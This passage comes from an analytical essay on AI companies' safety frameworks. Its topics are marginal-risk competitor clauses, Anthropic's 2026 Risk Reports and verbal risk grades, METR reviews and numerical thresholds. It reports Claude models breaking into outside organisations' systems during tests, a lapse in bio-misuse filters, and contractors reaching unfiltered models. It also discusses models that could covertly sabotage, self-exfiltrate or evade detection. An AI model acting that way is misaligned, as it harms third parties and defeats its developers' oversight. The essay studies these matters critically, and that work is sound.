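or 61%. Yet no single release adds more than about 1.5 in 10,000. If every company compares its model with what is already on the market, and the limit is an increase of 2 in 10,000, all five releases pass. If the companies instead measure from the starting point and allow a total increase of 5 in 10,000, the fifth release fails. After eight such releases the risk has more than doubled, and each 10% step is larger than the last.

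Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model can appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of "exponential growth" in risk if developers use existing models as the baseline, and calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a slippery slope. It says comparing new models with old ones still has some value, as long as that is not the only comparison. France's GAMAB rule for railways also compares new systems with existing ones, but it allows no increase in risk, so small increases cannot build up in the same way.

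A fixed baseline captures the total rise of 6.1 in 10,000, but the fifth company may then have to stop partly because of four increases it did not cause. The baseline also becomes harder to reconstruct over time. Someone who searches the web today will find answers written by AI, so a control group with "only the internet" no longer shows what people could do in 2021. Defences change too, and a flaw that would have been devastating in 2021 may be harmless now because everyone has repaired it.

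Developers could avoid much of this by reporting both how far the risk has risen since a fixed date and how much of that rise comes from the new model. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest to carry out because no developer controls the total.

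### What a rival's release permits

OpenAI's framework has a section on what to do if another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

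- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The second condition is the most useful to outsiders, because they would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its requirements. The third is weaker than it sounds, because a model that refused 30% of jailbreaks would meet it if a rival's model refused 20%. Only the first condition might rule out that model, and the framework does not define "meaningfully".

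OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. The three conditions do not apply to the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary decisions on whether safeguards are sufficient, so the group might accept somewhat weaker safeguards without treating the decision as an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 version has a similar provision for protecting model weights. The company may adjust its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This reasoning is more convincing for theft than for most other dangers, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when he can download a similar one. An earlier version went further, saying that Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but the company removed that line.

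### When copying a rival raises the total

The argument for these clauses assumes that a company can match a careless rival without making the world much more dangerous. To check this, the company has to know what the rival's model can do, how well the rival's safeguards work, and what would happen if it lowered its own. Williams and colleagues expect mistakes at every step. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, even though it had far better access to that model than to anyone else's. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's model may be better protected than it looks. Commercial pressure makes companies more likely to err towards lower safeguards.

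Even with perfect information, the risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may never have heard of the rival, or may lack the hardware to run its open-weight model, but may already have an account with the company that is about to relax its filters.

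The assumption is even weaker for loss of control, because a dangerous model at one company does not make a second company's model safer. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral objection with the example of laboratories that experiment on dangerous viruses. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the author does not think it can excuse itself by pointing to other laboratories that are just as careless. In a reply to critics of the post, the author begins another example with three AI developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The arithmetic is worth carrying through. The chance of at least one disaster is

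1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. Without the third developer it would be 1 − 0.2² = 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. If each developer instead had a 1% chance, the third would add 0.98 points, almost all of its own risk. A developer who counts only marginal risk therefore leaves out the most of its own risk when the overall risk is highest.

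Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI developers could face similar claims, particularly a company that recognised a risk, adopted safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none.

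### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's old policy also had a competitor clause. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it might lower its own requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that this would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note that this clause appeared in a footnote (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI commentary, last updated March 2026).

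With version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic reversed the starting point. Under the old policy it promised strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one it promises a lower level and will go further if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic justified the change by describing a collective action problem, a situation in which each party acting alone cannot bring about the result that all would prefer. The argument runs as follows:

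1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. Society should care about the total risk, whichever company it comes from.
3. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards, others may carry on with weaker ones.
4. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
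5. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe, so a company should not promise one regardless of what others do.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third is a prediction. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would instead credibly signal that the danger was serious, and might prompt the collective action that Anthropic says is missing.

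The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that Anthropic's own models add 2 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. The world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier only if its research and example reduce the risk from other developers by more than that. If the reduction is smaller, the world would be safer if Anthropic paused. The company can estimate the risk from its own models, with difficulty, but it is much harder to estimate how much worse its rivals would behave without it. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in believing that they would behave much worse.

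### What Anthropic still promises

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The "strong argument" standard and protection of the weights against state-level attackers are formally only recommendations to the industry. Anthropic expects to meet the "strong argument" standard for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it.

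Anthropic goes further in an appendix on competitors. The first two commitments below apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that meet its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Commitment | Will Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
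| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the most likely race, which falls between the first two rows, several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay then applies, because it has no clear lead and cannot say that every competitor has strong safeguards. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and the current version says that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Unlike the commitments in the appendix, this wording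 does not settle the decision in advance.

If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' in the Risk Report. It must also explain there how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the executives who normally do.

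These are real constraints, because the company would have to admit publicly that the risk was high. But Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A rival could use the same definition and treat Anthropic's models as part of the unavoidable risk. Koessler and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to.

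### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many readers took Anthropic's old commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic made the commitment look more binding than it was and failed to correct that impression. Williams and Freund are less troubled than some other critics, because a footnote had always made the promise conditional and they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause.

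The footnote is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it does not fully justify the new policy. It allowed Anthropic to respond if a particular rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its commitments in anticipation of a race that, by its own account, had not yet reached that point. Someone who had relied on the old text could reasonably feel that the terms had changed.

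Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the new policy but became more favourable as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the footnote when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

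They worry most that Anthropic will now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, and they doubt that disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

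They also argue that if, as Anthropic says, no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has written that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". The policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

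## Risk levels stated in words

Anthropic used to promise to keep risk below an acceptable level, but now promises to tell the public how large the risk is. Its first two Risk Reports under the new policy came out in February and August 2026. In both, Anthropic rates each threat with a word or short phrase. The February levels below come from Anthropic's own summary, and the August levels come from accounts by Axios and Zvi.

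| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (in February, "sabotage") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible, for biological risk as a whole |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | As above |

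The first threat is a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. The second is AI that speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power, or gives a model with dangerous goals new means to pursue them.

These terms don't form a clean scale. In February Anthropic rated three of the four threats "very low" but then summarized all four risks as "low", using the word both as a separate grade and as a loose name for everything near the bottom. In April it rated the overall misalignment risk of Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had gone up while the label stayed the same. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already used almost the same label, "very low, but not fully negligible", for Anthropic's models of summer 2025.

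Zvi went through the August report claim by claim and found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", so he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". He would be inclined to say "medium" on the same evidence.

### The nearest thing to a definition

The August report does contain a few probabilities, and the most interesting ones concern novel weapons. As Zvi relates them, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives the risk from one actor per decade:

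0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500

Anthropic discusses overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce. It calls each step "plausible but unlikely" and the whole sequence "highly unlikely". In this passage, "unlikely" means between 1% and 20%, and "highly unlikely" covers a range whose highest value is 400 times its lowest.

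Zvi thinks the inputs are too low, especially the chance of use, and objects to treating 1 in 50 as the pessimistic end when the uncertainty is this large. Even a risk described as "highly unlikely" can carry a lot of expected harm. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19 did. At the top of Anthropic's range, about 0.2% a year, the expected damage would be twice as high as in the COVID-19 example. These figures seem to describe the threat in general and not the part that Claude adds, so they can't be used to work out Anthropic's own contribution.

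### How "unlikely" becomes "low"

The misalignment verdict has the most elaborate argument behind it. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds, and treats the risk from each kind as a product:

chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

It then grades the factors in words. "Pervasive" misalignment appears in a broad range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss.

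| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Three more claims support this. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan or act without leaving traces that Anthropic would notice. The second is that the company's list of eight paths to catastrophe is good enough. These paths include a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code for a later model to use. The third is that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

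The contents list of Anthropic's August report gives four reasons for the "very unlikely" in the table. Experience with earlier models suggests that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to go wrong suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The specific training of the current models also suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely", and the alignment assessment suggests that it is "unlikely".

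Can two "unlikelys" and two "somewhat unlikelys" add up to "very unlikely"? They can, if the four pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and that each piece of evidence alone would move an undecided person from even odds to that figure. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 35% is 7 to 13, so all four together give

1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 × 1/4 ≈ 0.018,

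or a chance of about 1.8%. That deserves the name "very unlikely".

The trouble is that the four pieces share an assumption. If models can hide what they are doing, a clean record, a clean training run and a clean assessment all become much weaker evidence at once, in the way that one flood disables both pumps in a fault tree. Say there is a 20% chance that the models do have strong covert capabilities, and that the evidence would then be worthless, which puts the undecided person back at 50%. The total becomes

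0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 11%,

about six times as high. Anthropic knows about this weakness. According to Zvi, it concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were false. What the words cannot convey is how much the concession costs. An 11% chance might still pass as "unlikely", but it is hard to call it "very unlikely".

Zvi accepts several of the claims but doesn't see how Anthropic could be even "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment that it has, by definition, failed to detect. He also thinks a list of eight dangers gives little comfort if the company designed its defences around those same eight. Finally, he points out that the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so once Anthropic had rated engineered misalignment as a "low" risk, it could not consistently rate the whole as "very low".

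### Why the misalignment level rose

Constantin reports that Anthropic raised its stated risk level to "low" while saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company disclosed three cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of roughly 481 million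 transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In its February Risk Report, which was mainly about Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". An early version of the model had already broken into somebody's systems by then, and Anthropic did not know. A single incident is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, but it is better evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a warning sign, and several of the claims above depend on its noticing. Zvi makes this objection about the three July cases, which came to light only because trouble at OpenAI prompted a search.

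The increase was reasonable, but Anthropic changed the word because it had become less sure, and its central estimate hardly moved. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident its authors are in the finding. When a single word covers both, a reader cannot tell whether "low" means a somewhat larger risk or the same small risk estimated from weaker evidence.

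People inside Anthropic also disagreed about the choice of word. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents and Slack channels. The published review described the decision to raise the level as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised one passage as more reassuring than the record supported and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without addressing them in more detail. The review was not independent, as the model pointed out, because Claude was reviewing Claude, but it gave outsiders information about the decision that they would not otherwise have had.

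### 133 million exchanges without filters

The other revision was retroactive. In August Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers it introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate them, until April 2026. Constantin reports that the lapse covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled of the attackers it worries about.

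Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

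The February report listed the classifiers among the protections supporting its risk rating and did not cover the feedback platforms. Anthropic has now corrected its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Few companies revise their own safety assessments for the worse, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. The correction also gives a rare hint of how much risk one step on its scale represents. Anthropic changed its verdict by one word after finding a gap in its main safeguard that had been open to 50,000 people for eleven months. That may be right, since Anthropic found no harm. But it has not said whether a step means twice the risk or ten times the risk, so readers can't tell how large the correction was. The company also said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist, which is a reason to read all its verdicts as somewhat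 optimistic.

### What the benefits have to outweigh

In February Anthropic took a few pages to argue that the benefits justify the risks. It said that staying at the frontier lets it put extra effort into valuable uses of AI, such as biology and medicine, develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform governments and the public with a credibility it would otherwise lack. Its examples included discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published methods for resisting jailbreaks, and support for California's Senate Bill 53. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

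The test did not rest on a calculation. Anthropic reasoned that it did not have to rely heavily on the argument while the risks were "low", but might have to "if and when risks rise". Its verdicts also left out the possibility that, by showing what can be done and drawing in investment, the company is helping less careful developers build dangerous models sooner. Anthropic listed this as a caveat and called it hard to analyse.

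By August some of the risk levels had risen. Anthropic reached the same conclusion as before and cited a longer list of its beneficial actions, which now included withholding Mythos Preview from general release. Zvi sees merit in both sides of the argument but says Anthropic cannot be objective about it.

Makers of medical devices weigh risks against benefits for one device at a time, while Anthropic counts the benefits of its own existence as a leading AI company. It would have nearly all of those benefits whether or not it released any particular model, so it can use them to justify almost any single release as long as it believes that falling behind would make it lose its position. A release can fail this test only if some level of risk would outweigh the benefits, and Anthropic has not specified one.

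### What METR made of the verdicts

Anthropic has let METR review several of these assessments, on widely varying terms. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's view of the August misalignment verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but altered none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto is still a problem because readers never see the reviews that a company has blocked. A later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), presents METR as questioning the Risk Report's methodology.

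METR's reviews of the chapters on automated research show most clearly that a reviewer can accept a stated risk level but reject the argument for it. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because its automated tests had become too easy to settle the matter. METR did not think this adequately supported the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed with "very low" on Anthropic's original evidence alone, but accepted the rating because it had other evidence about the model (METR, 2026).

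For the August report, METR had much better access, including to a private version and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what the company had removed. (In METR's companion study of how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.) In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had found they had not. Agreeing that a risk is "low" is easier than agreeing on whether a threshold has been crossed,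 because people with quite different views of the facts can all call the same risk low.

### What other developers put in their system cards

OpenAI used to publish an overall level too. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it scored each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and the worst score became the model's overall score. The August 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model medium overall because of its ability to persuade. The current framework has no overall score, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give one.

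Other companies' 2025 cards also lack an overall risk level. Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model had reached none of the critical capability levels. xAI's card for Grok 4 consisted largely of rates, such as how often the model answered harmful requests or lied under pressure. Meta's card for Llama 4 came closest to a statement about risk, finding that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, judges the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

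A finding that a model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold is easier to check than a risk level like "low", because a critic can compare the test results with the wording of the threshold and argue that the company got it wrong, as METR did. But such a finding covers only what the model can do. In its verdicts, Anthropic also tries to account for the safeguards, the attackers and its own mistakes, so the discovery of the missing filters could change one of them. That discovery would not have changed a finding about a capability threshold.

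### How people read "unlikely"

In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, recalls that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixed meanings for such phrases, including about 30% for "probably not" and about 7% for "almost certainly not".

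The IPCC has tried the same remedy. In its reports "unlikely" means a chance of at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from a report and asked what probabilities the authors had intended. The answers differed widely and leaned towards 50%, even when the volunteers could look up the official meanings. Their opinions about climate change also affected how they read the terms. A later study by Budescu and colleagues, with samples from 24 countries, also found that answers leaned towards 50%. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought readers closer to what the authors meant.

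Harris and Corner, in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), found that people attach a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is worse. If these results carry over to AI, many readers will take "very unlikely" in a passage about catastrophe to mean a larger chance than Anthropic intends, so the vague wording will not always make the company look better.

Specialists wouldn't necessarily do better, because they learn different scales. American intelligence agencies now define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. An analyst trained on that scale would conclude that Anthropic sees at least a 5% chance of severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. A climate scientist would allow for any figure from 0% to 10%. An aviation engineer is used to reading "extremely improbable" as one in a billion per flight-hour.

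"Low risk" is even vaguer than "unlikely" because it mixes likelihood with severity. One reader may take it to mean that a catastrophe is improbable, and another that the expected harm is small. A threat that could kill millions can be improbable and still have a large expected harm.

### When a number would be invented

The best argument for stating risk in words is that Anthropic doesn't have the numbers. Nobody can turn a survey of 16 colleagues into a probability of catastrophe. If the company had written "0.3% a year" in February, the figure would have looked like a measurement, and people would have quoted it, compared it with nuclear limits and forgotten where it came from. NASA's managers had a precise figure for the probability of losing a shuttle, and it did more harm than having no figure because it kept them from seeing how little they knew. Kent heard the same argument from colleagues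 he called "poets", who thought that odds would make judgements look more precise than they were.

Developers can also use words to rank risks honestly when they can't quantify them. Anthropic evidently came to think that the risk in February was greater than it had believed at the time, and it could say so without claiming to know a number for either level of risk.

However, numbers seem to let forecasters express more of what they know than words do. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts of political events to a few broad categories like those in official scales. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. This evidence applies only partly to AI catastrophes, because those forecasters found out within months whether they had been right, and nobody gets that kind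 of practice with AI catastrophes.

But Anthropic could keep words such as "low" and print a range beside each one, as the climate studies recommend, instead of a single figure such as "0.3%". The range could be as wide as Anthropic's uncertainty requires. It has already published estimates for novel weapons that differ by a factor of 400, a spread too wide to be mistaken for a measurement. With ranges, readers could tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" means that the risk has doubled or grown tenfold.

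## Thresholds stated in numbers

Developers state some of their limits in numbers, but none of these is a probability of catastrophe. They have published figures for the size of a harm, test scores and the pace of AI research, and OpenAI has recently proposed one for how well a model predicts text. An outsider can check such a figure more easily than a word like "low". But a limit on a test score or the pace of research limits risk only if risk rises and falls with that measure.

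### How large a harm must be

Three documents set a minimum size for the harms they cover. The last column below divides the damage by the deaths.

| Document | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
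| xAI, framework of August 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | $10 million |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same threshold as California. The three documents' ratios of money to lives differ by a factor of ten, so their writers probably chose round numbers without weighing one against the other. Britain's HSE used a value of about £1 million for preventing a death. At that value, the financial threshold in all three documents represents much more harm than the threshold for deaths.

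California's figure applies to a single incident. If a model helped with 100 separate attacks that killed ten people each, it would contribute to 1,000 deaths without reaching the threshold.

None of the three documents sets a maximum probability for the harms it defines. A model with a 1 in 10 chance each year of helping to kill 5,000 people poses a risk of "severe harm" in OpenAI's sense, and so does a model with a 1 in 10 million chance. The expected deaths are 500 a year for the first model and 0.0005 for the second. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, pairs its figure of 100 deaths with a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year.

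The research group SaferAI looked for such pairs in its audit of twelve companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two colleagues checked the scores for consistency. For defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, Meta scored highest at 22%. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI 13%, and almost all the others below 10%. No company scored above 10% on the criterion that asks for a tolerance combining probability and severity. The researchers also found almost nothing about how the companies had set their tolerances or whether they had sought outside advice.

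NVIDIA came close in one respect, with a numerical scheme that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability", but the auditors found no evidence that it applied the scheme to particular paths to harm.

SaferAI scored companies on what they had written, so a careful company with a sparse document would score badly. A company could also score well with a limit that was far too loose, because the auditors checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third overall. The audit used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The current version still sets no maximum probability of harm, so the audit's main finding also holds for Anthropic.

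### Limits on test scores

xAI, which makes the Grok models, set two limits in August 2025 that a tester can apply directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes them in its 2025 indicators. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio. It must also be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

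How much risk does an answer rate of 1 in 20 allow? Suppose that an attacker needs answers to five restricted questions, and that the model answers each one 5% of the time, independently. With one try at each question, the chance of getting all five answers is

0.05⁵ ≈ 3 in 10 million.

If the attacker can rephrase each question 50 times, it becomes

(1 − 0.95⁵⁰)⁵ ≈ 67%.

As with OpenAI's refusal rates, the risk from a model that passes the test depends on how many attempts the company allows, which the test doesn't measure. The risk also depends on which questions the model answers. A model could pass a 200-question test while answering nine of the questions, and those nine might be harmless or might be the ones an attacker needs most.

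xAI's limit on dishonesty, which it uses as its threshold for loss of control, is harder to defend. A model that lies in 49% of the cases passes. Lying to a user under pressure is a bad sign, but it is quite different from evading the developer's oversight, and a model that rarely lies to users could still evade oversight. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied either limit to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards.

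The two audits classify the first limit differently. The Future of Life Institute treats it as a quantitative risk threshold, while SaferAI concluded that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. But refusing dangerous questions is a safeguard, and a maximum answer rate of 1 in 20 looks very much like such a standard, though a loose one.

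A company can also withdraw a numerical threshold. According to SaferAI, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out. SaferAI doesn't show that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

Under a 2024 policy from Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, the company would have to plan a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before going much further if a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Programming skill is a poor measure of danger, but it can be a good enough signal of when to test for it. The EU uses the amount of training computation in much the same way. Such a threshold has to prompt testing early enough, and the policy gave no strong reason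 to think that 50% would do so for dangerous capabilities in biology, for example.

### Twice the usual pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most detailed numerical threshold in any current framework. It covers fields such as weapons, robotics and AI, but for now the company tests only for AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields. A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways.

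One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, which the company defines as no more than five times what the staff costs. If its scientists and engineers cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

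- Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The comparison is with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
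- The trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by

3 × 3 = 9.

The threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year, equal to two years of ninefold gains (9 × 9), not the 18-fold gain that "double" might suggest.

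This makes the threshold harder to reach than it sounds, because AI can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build data centres. If computing power still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so that is three years' progress in one. If AI only doubled the pace of work on algorithms, they would improve ninefold and the combined gain would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate of overall progress.

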